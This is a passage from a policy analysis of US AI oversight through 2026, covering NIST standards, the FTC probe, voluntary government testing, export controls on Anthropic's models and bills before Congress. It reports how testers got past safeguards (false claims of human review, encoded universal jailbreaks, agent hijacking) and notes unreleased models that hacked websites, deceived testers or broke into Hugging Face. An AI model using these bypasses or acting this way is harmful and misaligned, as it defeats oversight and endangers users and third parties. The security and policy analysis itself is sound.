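NIST's work gets most of its legal force from other people's decisions to adopt it. For example, Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings of a weapon part. One requirement is to limit failed login attempts. NIST published the document in June 2015 for agencies to use in their contracts, and it did not bind any company by itself.

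Later that year the Defense Department rewrote a standard contract clause so that contractors had to meet the requirements by the end of 2017. In late 2020 it began requiring many of them to grade themselves and report their scores. Scores run from −203 to 110, and a company gets 110 if it meets all 110 requirements.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who defraud the government.

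NIST had no power to enforce its recommendations, but a company could still pay millions of dollars for ignoring them, because the Defense Department put them in the contract and the Justice Department pursued the company that broke it. The Defense Department also chose which version applied. When NIST revised the requirements in 2024, the department told contractors to keep following the previous version.

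The case also shows the weakness of self-assessment, since MORSECORP's false score stood for more than two years. The Defense Department has since begun phasing in outside assessments for contractors with more sensitive information.

A federal agency that buys AI could use the same method, for example by requiring NIST's center to test a model before the agency pays for it. This would affect only developers that want the contract. The agency would also need a more specific text than the AI Risk Management Framework, which has no equivalent to the 110 requirements that an assessor can check one by one.

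### Regulations, customers and insurers

A regulator can make a standard legally binding on companies that don't sell to the government by citing it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The Drug Enforcement Administration did this in its 2010 rule on electronic prescriptions for drugs such as opioids, which requires doctors to prove their identity in two ways before they sign a prescription. If one of those ways is a physical device, it has to meet the 2001 edition of NIST's encryption standard. On its own, the standard was compulsory only for federal agencies, but the rule extended it to private medical practices.

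A regulation of this kind normally adopts one particular edition of a standard. NIST published a new edition of the encryption standard in 2019, but that alone did not change what doctors had to do, because only the regulator can amend its rule. The resulting delay is tolerable for encryption, which changes slowly, but it would be a serious problem for AI tests, because leading models soon become too capable for them. A regulator would need a quick way to replace any benchmark named in its rule.

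Private customers can impose standards too. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalized its plan for voluntary cybersecurity assessments of advanced models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) argued that banks and other regulated companies might come to treat these assessments as a seal of inspection. This is plausible, since banks have to answer to their own regulators for the technology they buy. A developer could then legally skip the assessment but have trouble selling its model to banks. However, banks can insist on good results only if they can see them, and the White House had not published the tests or said which results it would disclose.

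Insurers can enforce a security practice through their application forms. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the manufacturer had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could ask AI developers about NIST's guidance in the same way. But insurers need some idea of how often accidents happen and what they cost, and they have little experience of accidents with frontier models.

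### How courts use voluntary standards

A standard can matter in a lawsuit even if no regulation or contract mentions it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what reasonable care is.

A South Carolina case shows how a nonbinding standard can be used as evidence in court. A girl broke her leg on climbing bars at her elementary school, and her family sued the school district. The trial judge excluded the Consumer Product Safety Commission's playground guidelines and an industry standard because neither was binding on the district, and the jury found for the district. In 2000 the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, holding that the jury should have heard this evidence even though the district had no legal duty to follow either document.

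*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites this case among others and argues that frameworks like NIST's are becoming legal requirements in practice. That goes further than the evidence, because the cases it cites on reasonable care are about other industries and none was decided on the basis of the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework would also be harder for a jury to apply than a playground guideline, which might say how deep the wood chips under the bars should be. A plaintiff could use the framework to show that a company never tested its system for an obvious danger. It would be much less useful against a company that tested the system, found a risk and decided to accept it.

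Following a standard doesn't guarantee that a company will win a lawsuit. Fryc notes that courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. This may matter to AI developers, since many publish long reports on the dangers of their own models.

All of this happens after someone has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful before a release, but it's a weak deterrent if the damage could exceed what the company can pay, or if nobody can prove which model caused it.

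### State laws that reward following NIST's framework

Some states have passed laws that give NIST's framework a more definite legal role. The best-known, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, does business there, or makes a product that residents use. Fryc explains that it gives companies that comply with NIST's framework, or another recognized one, an affirmative defense, meaning a reason for a court to find them not liable.

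The defense is only for companies that discover their own violations, and compliance with NIST's guidance matters when they do so through an internal review. The law also forbids little. For private companies, it mainly bans AI built or used with the intention of doing certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A developer that carelessly released a model with dangerous hacking skills would probably not break this law, so it wouldn't need the defense.

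The Texas defense refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, so NIST can change what a company in Texas has to do to qualify without a vote in the Texas legislature. This keeps the law up to date but exposes it to federal politics, such as the White House's 2025 recommendation that NIST drop misinformation and diversity from the framework. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* avoids that exposure for state agencies and local governments by calling for a code of ethics that aligns with version 1.0 of the framework, so later editions would not automatically count.

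Colorado passed a law in 2024 that went much further, but later repealed and replaced it. The law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Companies could have shown reasonable care by running a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). This would have made NIST's voluntary framework the most obvious way to meet a legal duty.

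Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old law was due to take effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management program and the affirmative defenses. The new law is mainly about transparency and consumers' rights. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies that adopted NIST's framework to comply with the old law may still find it useful, but the new law doesn't reward them for using it.

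Bills in other states would give NIST's framework legal weight in different ways. Fryc describes a Washington bill that would presume companies complied with the law if they followed the framework. A New York bill would require companies to follow it or another standard that the state's attorney general picks. California and New York already require frontier developers to disclose how they use outside standards, but let them choose which standards to use.

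### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Unlike NIST, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has compulsory powers over companies. In the summer of 2026, it began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation became public on September 30, a day after AI leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

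On October 14 the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The companies' unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, and that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

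A company can decline an invitation from NIST's center, but not a demand like this from the FTC. It can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to.

The FTC needs a violation of law, usually an unfair or deceptive practice, to go beyond gathering evidence. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

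Deception is probably the easier case to make against an AI company. If a developer advertises that it follows NIST's framework and does not, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. This is another way for a voluntary standard to become binding, but perversely, it doesn't reach companies that promise nothing about safety. An unfairness case doesn't require a broken promise, but it fits the recent incidents awkwardly because no consumer had bought the unreleased models, and the websites they hacked belonged to other organizations.

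The FTC can impose severe restrictions once it has a case. It accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and of failing to test the system's accuracy first. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, but customers had already been harmed, and the company had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. According to Curi, Anthropic has warned investors that the current investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

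The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has echoed the view that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe. But consumer protection law doesn't require companies to show the FTC that a model is safe before they release it. To block the release of a dangerous model, the FTC would have to learn of it in time, identify a law that the company was about to break, and persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction. Under a licensing law, the developer couldn't release the model until it had made the case that the model was safe.

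## How has voluntary testing worked in the United States?

Voluntary testing has given the US government early access to models from leading American developers, and it has led at least two of those developers to fix security flaws. No published case shows that it delayed or stopped a release. When officials became alarmed about a model in June 2026, they used export controls, which are compulsory, and its developer took it offline for more than two weeks.

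### The agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the center, then still called AISI, in the first agreements, which date from August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would get major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentioned no minimum testing time and no duty to act on the center's suggestions. Such memoranda usually aren't enforceable in court, so a company could probably withdraw without a penalty.

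Both companies kept their agreements with the center after President Trump rescinded the policy behind them, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The center and the companies later renegotiated the terms to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new terms are not public, but the stated purpose has shifted. In 2024 the center talked about the science of AI safety, whereas NIST's announcement of May 5, 2026 gave more weight to national security and to understanding "the state of international AI competition".

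That announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Their agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterward, and research. Axios noted that the news came a day after reports that the administration was considering a requirement to clear new models in advance. The companies must have started negotiating before those reports, but a developer that expects a mandate has good reason to volunteer first.

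Five companies have now announced agreements, which closes much of the coverage gap that the Congressional Research Service identified in the original two agreements. Neither announcement named Meta. The arrangement is also a poor fit for developers of open-weight models, because a company that fixes a flaw after publishing the weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This number is hard to interpret because the center hasn't said which models it tested, how many of the tests took place before release, how many found something worrying, or what the developers did in response. The case for voluntary testing would be much stronger if the evaluations had led to 30 changes than if they had led to two.

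The center used to publish more. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, so voluntary testing is compatible with some openness. But the public may now have less information. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the center had removed documents about its testing agreements (Khanna (2026)).

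### Findings that changed a product

The best-documented case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center's testers found two new vulnerabilities in it. The testers first thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

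This was a success, and OpenAI's staff might not have found the attack, since it required expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI. But it was not a success for pre-deployment evaluation, because the testers attacked the version of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had already released. The center's early access to ChatGPT Agent had helped them understand how it worked.

Anthropic's case is closer to what the agreements promised. Its classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. American and British government testers attacked several versions, some before the release of the models they protected. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak,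 a single method for getting many kinds of harmful answers, by encoding the conversation to evade the classifiers. Anthropic patched the first problem and redesigned the safeguards in response to the second, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic did not separate the American center's findings from those of the British institute, which has a much larger budget.

These results depended on unusually generous access. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected versions of its models, details of how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores for each attempt. At critical times the two sides talked every day. Such cooperation is probably the best argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary, because a company legally required to hand over a model might supply only the minimum and let its lawyers answer the questions.

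Both companies published these accounts on the same day, September 12, 2025, and both had an interest in showing that cooperation works. The accounts are detailed enough to be credible, but the companies chose which cases to describe. The findings were also the kind that developers welcome. The hole in ChatGPT Agent was bad for OpenAI's customers and quick to repair. A much harder test of cooperation would be a finding that meant delaying a profitable product for three months while a competitor released its own. Neither company described such a finding, and outsiders can't tell whether none has ever come up or whether one did and the company released the product anyway.

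### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 (June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register) added a second voluntary process on top of these agreements and put different people in charge.

The order gave the work to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, and set a 60-day deadline. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. NIST's center had by then spent nearly two years testing unreleased models, but under the order NIST could only advise.

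Clause (a) calls for the classified hacking tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model. It then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consulting a shorter list of officials that omits NIST. The phrase could refer to the threshold alone, but most commentators think it also includes deciding whether each model is covered. If they are wrong, the order doesn't name anyone to make that decision. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

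The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging hacking ability, since few organizations know more about how real attacks work. But giving this job to an intelligence agency has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency. And the NSA breaks into foreign networks itself, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

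Clause (b) describes the three parts of the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which would get the model early to strengthen their defenses. A bank, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals had access to a similar one.

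The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the framework. The period also ends when the model goes to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't provide for what happens if the government finds a serious problem on day 29. Congressional Research Service analysts identified other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. They also noted that the order provided no new money.

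Clause (c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, applies only to "this section", so it does not take away powers that officials have under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that statutes give to each department. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak.

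On June 12, the government directed Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This was the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

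The directive's legal basis was export control law, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The directive could therefore reach a Canadian programmer in Ohio. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export control authority on a particular frontier model. The exact instrument is less certain because the government did not publish it. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, identifies it as an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security under the Export Control Reform Act. The bureau can use such a letter to notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular item, without first writing a general rule.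 Lutnick's later letter to Anthropic supports this account, because he wrote that a license was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The government had therefore imposed a licensing requirement on one model, three days after its release and ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. This was probably consistent with the order, because clause (c) is narrowly worded, but it would have surprised anyone who took the order as a promise that the government would only make requests.

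The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that it came after officials saw a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

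If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. But Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. Officials may have worried more about what else the Amazon researchers' method could unlock than about what the researchers found, which would be a reasonable concern in the first days after a launch.

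On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing.

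NIST's center has more experience of testing such models than any other government body, but it had only a supporting part and doesn't seem to have made the decision to suspend. Its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the center thought this of the old safeguards too, either its judgment did not prevent the suspension or officials did not ask for it in time.

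The episode also showed that the voluntary system had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Every current model has some jailbreaks, and Anthropic argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to the whole industry. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they require, and how easily people could discover them. Such a scale would have helped in June, because a narrow method that exposed only what eight other models could already do would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

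Anthropic said the government should have the power to block a release under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June directive came without detailed reasons or a deadline. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency actions, so a company that disagrees with a decision has few options besides negotiation. Under a licensing law, developers could face a greater burden overall but still have a fairer process in a dispute.

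Semafor reported that by June 26 the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to users approved by the government. Semafor also described the reviews under the June order as "nominally voluntary". A company can legally refuse such a request, but refusing is harder two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best model offline. Companies' cooperation since June 2026 is therefore weaker evidence for the voluntary approach than their earlier cooperation, because some of it may come from fear of another directive.

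### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House briefed companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, Semafor reported, and people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. It may therefore have changed little for companies that already had agreements.

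On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework, so the public still can't check it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its publication, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has seen the procedure can plan a launch around it, while a smaller one has to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what it involves.

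The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government responded in September with 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

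There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and some would amount to instructions for an attack. But this doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes, who can see a company's model, how officials choose trusted partners, or what happens after a bad result. NIST withholds its test photographs from face recognition companies but still publishes the test rules and every product's error rates.

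Another criticism, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The federation, a science policy nonprofit, proposes that the models be assessed by research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the government funds but outside organizations run. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

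A single agency often both sets a limit and applies it, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does for mattresses. But the commission's limit of 200 kilowatts is public, and a manufacturer that disputes a result can burn another mattress in front of witnesses. If the threshold and tests are secret, neither a developer nor anyone who thinks a dangerous model got through can show that the NSA has made a mistake. The federation's proposal would help with measurement errors, but it would do less about a threshold set at the wrong level, since the public still wouldn't know what the threshold was.

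### The center in November 2026

The center that pioneered this testing was underfunded by the fall of 2026. ABC News reported on November 8 that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, had already urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took over. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter calls his departure a resignation in one place but elsewhere cites reports that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run the center since then.

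Reports that the center has stopped publishing its research need some qualification. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a June report in *The Wall Street Journal*, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the executive order. Later that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). ABC News reported in November that publication had stopped.

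But NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models between July and September, guidance on testing accidents in October, and a draft on measuring uplift in November. It includes no recent report devoted to an American model. Khanna also complained that the latest reports on Chinese models leave out propaganda and censorship, which the center was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The center seems to have kept publishing on some subjects but not others, and the most important omission is the unreleased American models that the voluntary agreements are about. For example, the center has published how easily GLM-5.2 can be jailbroken, but buyers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the center thought of Fable 5.

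ABC News also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the change could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

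In June, officials above the center made the important decisions, and testers with a direct line to the White House might have persuaded them to compare Fable 5 with other models before acting. But the arrangement would also make it easier to change an unwelcome result. Because it is informal, no public rule governs who may see a draft report or ask for edits. More attention from the White House would not guarantee more money, since Congress decides the center's funding.

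### The self-policing pact and the Clayton task force

The administration's latest approach relies even more on the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations, and board oversight of frontier development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). The accord also encourages them to meet regularly to set standards. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, was not among the six companies.

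The promise on internal security is valuable because testing shortly before release can miss harm that models do earlier. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, when their models were not yet on sale, so a government review shortly before release would have come too late. The value of the promised evaluations depends on who counts as independent, especially whether a company can choose its own evaluator and keep the results private.

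ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies carry out the pact. The pact may have given the FTC some public promises to enforce. The FTC could more easily enforce a specific promise, such as an outside evaluation of every new model, than a general one to strengthen security.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that the FTC's chair would help lead it. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

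Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Clayton would let the six companies set up a similar body for AI. Nguyen supports the idea but warned that nobody would trust the companies if they alone defined safety and judged their own work.

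By mid-October the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). The FTC's demands that month for documents from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this approach. But relying on existing law gives the task force no new powers. An FTC case can take years, and the June directive showed how blunt export controls are.

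In November the White House said Trump had formally established the task force and had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. As of early December 2026, neither group appears to have published recommendations.

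## What would the regulators proposed in Congress be able to do?

Most of the proposals before Congress would make AI developers publish reports and open their records to outside reviewers, and several would let the government stop a dangerous model. Only one would require official permission for every advanced model. None has become law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

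Members of Congress have formally introduced three of the six main proposals. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with audits and emergencies. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to take part in federal testing before releasing a model. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would require approval for advanced models and outlaw the most capable ones.

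The other three are drafts. House members published one of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for comment in June 2026. Only press reports describe the other two drafts, one from a group of senators and one from Anthropic, and the drafts' terms may have changed since.

The table lists the proposals roughly from weakest to strongest. Two bills define an advanced model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps).

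| Proposal | Covers | Reviewer | Can the government stop a release? | Heaviest penalty | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Private auditors that NIST's center licenses | Only by suing over a broken rule | $1 million a day | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| Anthropic's draft | Advanced models | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes, if a judge agrees | Not reported | Blocks some |
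| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger developers | Private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | Yes, by emergency order | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Blocks laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | In dispute | Yes, but the company can go to court | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
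| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part in testing | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum | No clause |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI systems | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, every release needs approval | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Not in the sponsors' summary |

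### Audits and reports

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act with four colleagues on June 4, 2026. Obernolte wanted a "clear federal framework" that would encourage innovation and protect Americans from new risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before to publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

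Private auditors would check both the plan and the company's compliance. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office, NIST's center would license these auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Every large developer would have to hire one and give it enough access to do the audit. The center could revoke an auditor's license if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it gets now, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

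Some in the industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The newspaper's opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* replied that developers are otherwise "grading their own homework" and that catastrophic risks are too serious for optional checks. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks voluntary testing is enough, but it doesn't address the worry about data, which is reasonable because one auditor might hold the secrets of several competing companies.

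The same six members rewrote the governance part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred it to two committees and lists no action since. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said the bill would focus oversight on the largest developers and give them "clear rules of the road".

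The duties in the FRONTIER Act grow with the size of the company. Any developer whose model passes 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

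A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also have to register with the government, publish a risk plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and report every three months on risks from models it uses internally. These reports could reveal problems like the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models.

Companies that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier, a private firm, would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, which NIST's center can get only if the developer agrees.

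The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable one. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the problems. The verifier would then have a week to give its opinion on whether the response was enough, and the government would get the whole exchange within 30 days of the original report.

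However, the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix anything. It sets fines for refusing access or failing to respond, so a developer that responded on time but declined to make the changes might not be fined. The Commerce Department could perhaps require fixes, because the bill directs it to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers and may apply only to them.

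The verifier's standard is also weaker than it sounds. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 2% chance that it causes a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on simple arithmetic the model passes, though few people would accept a 2% chance of disaster from a power plant. The people harmed may also not be those who benefit.

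Another weakness is that officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a future model could be dangerous even if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it doesn't write any one testing method into law. Licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke a license if a verifier's work failed in practice. This is an advantage in a field where benchmarks go out of date within months. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier might win more business than a careful one.

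### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would go beyond audits by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its sale.

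Suppose a verifier concludes on March 1 that a company's model could help a novice make a deadly virus. The verifier has 72 hours to tell the secretary. On March 4 the secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company would normally get a warning first and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.

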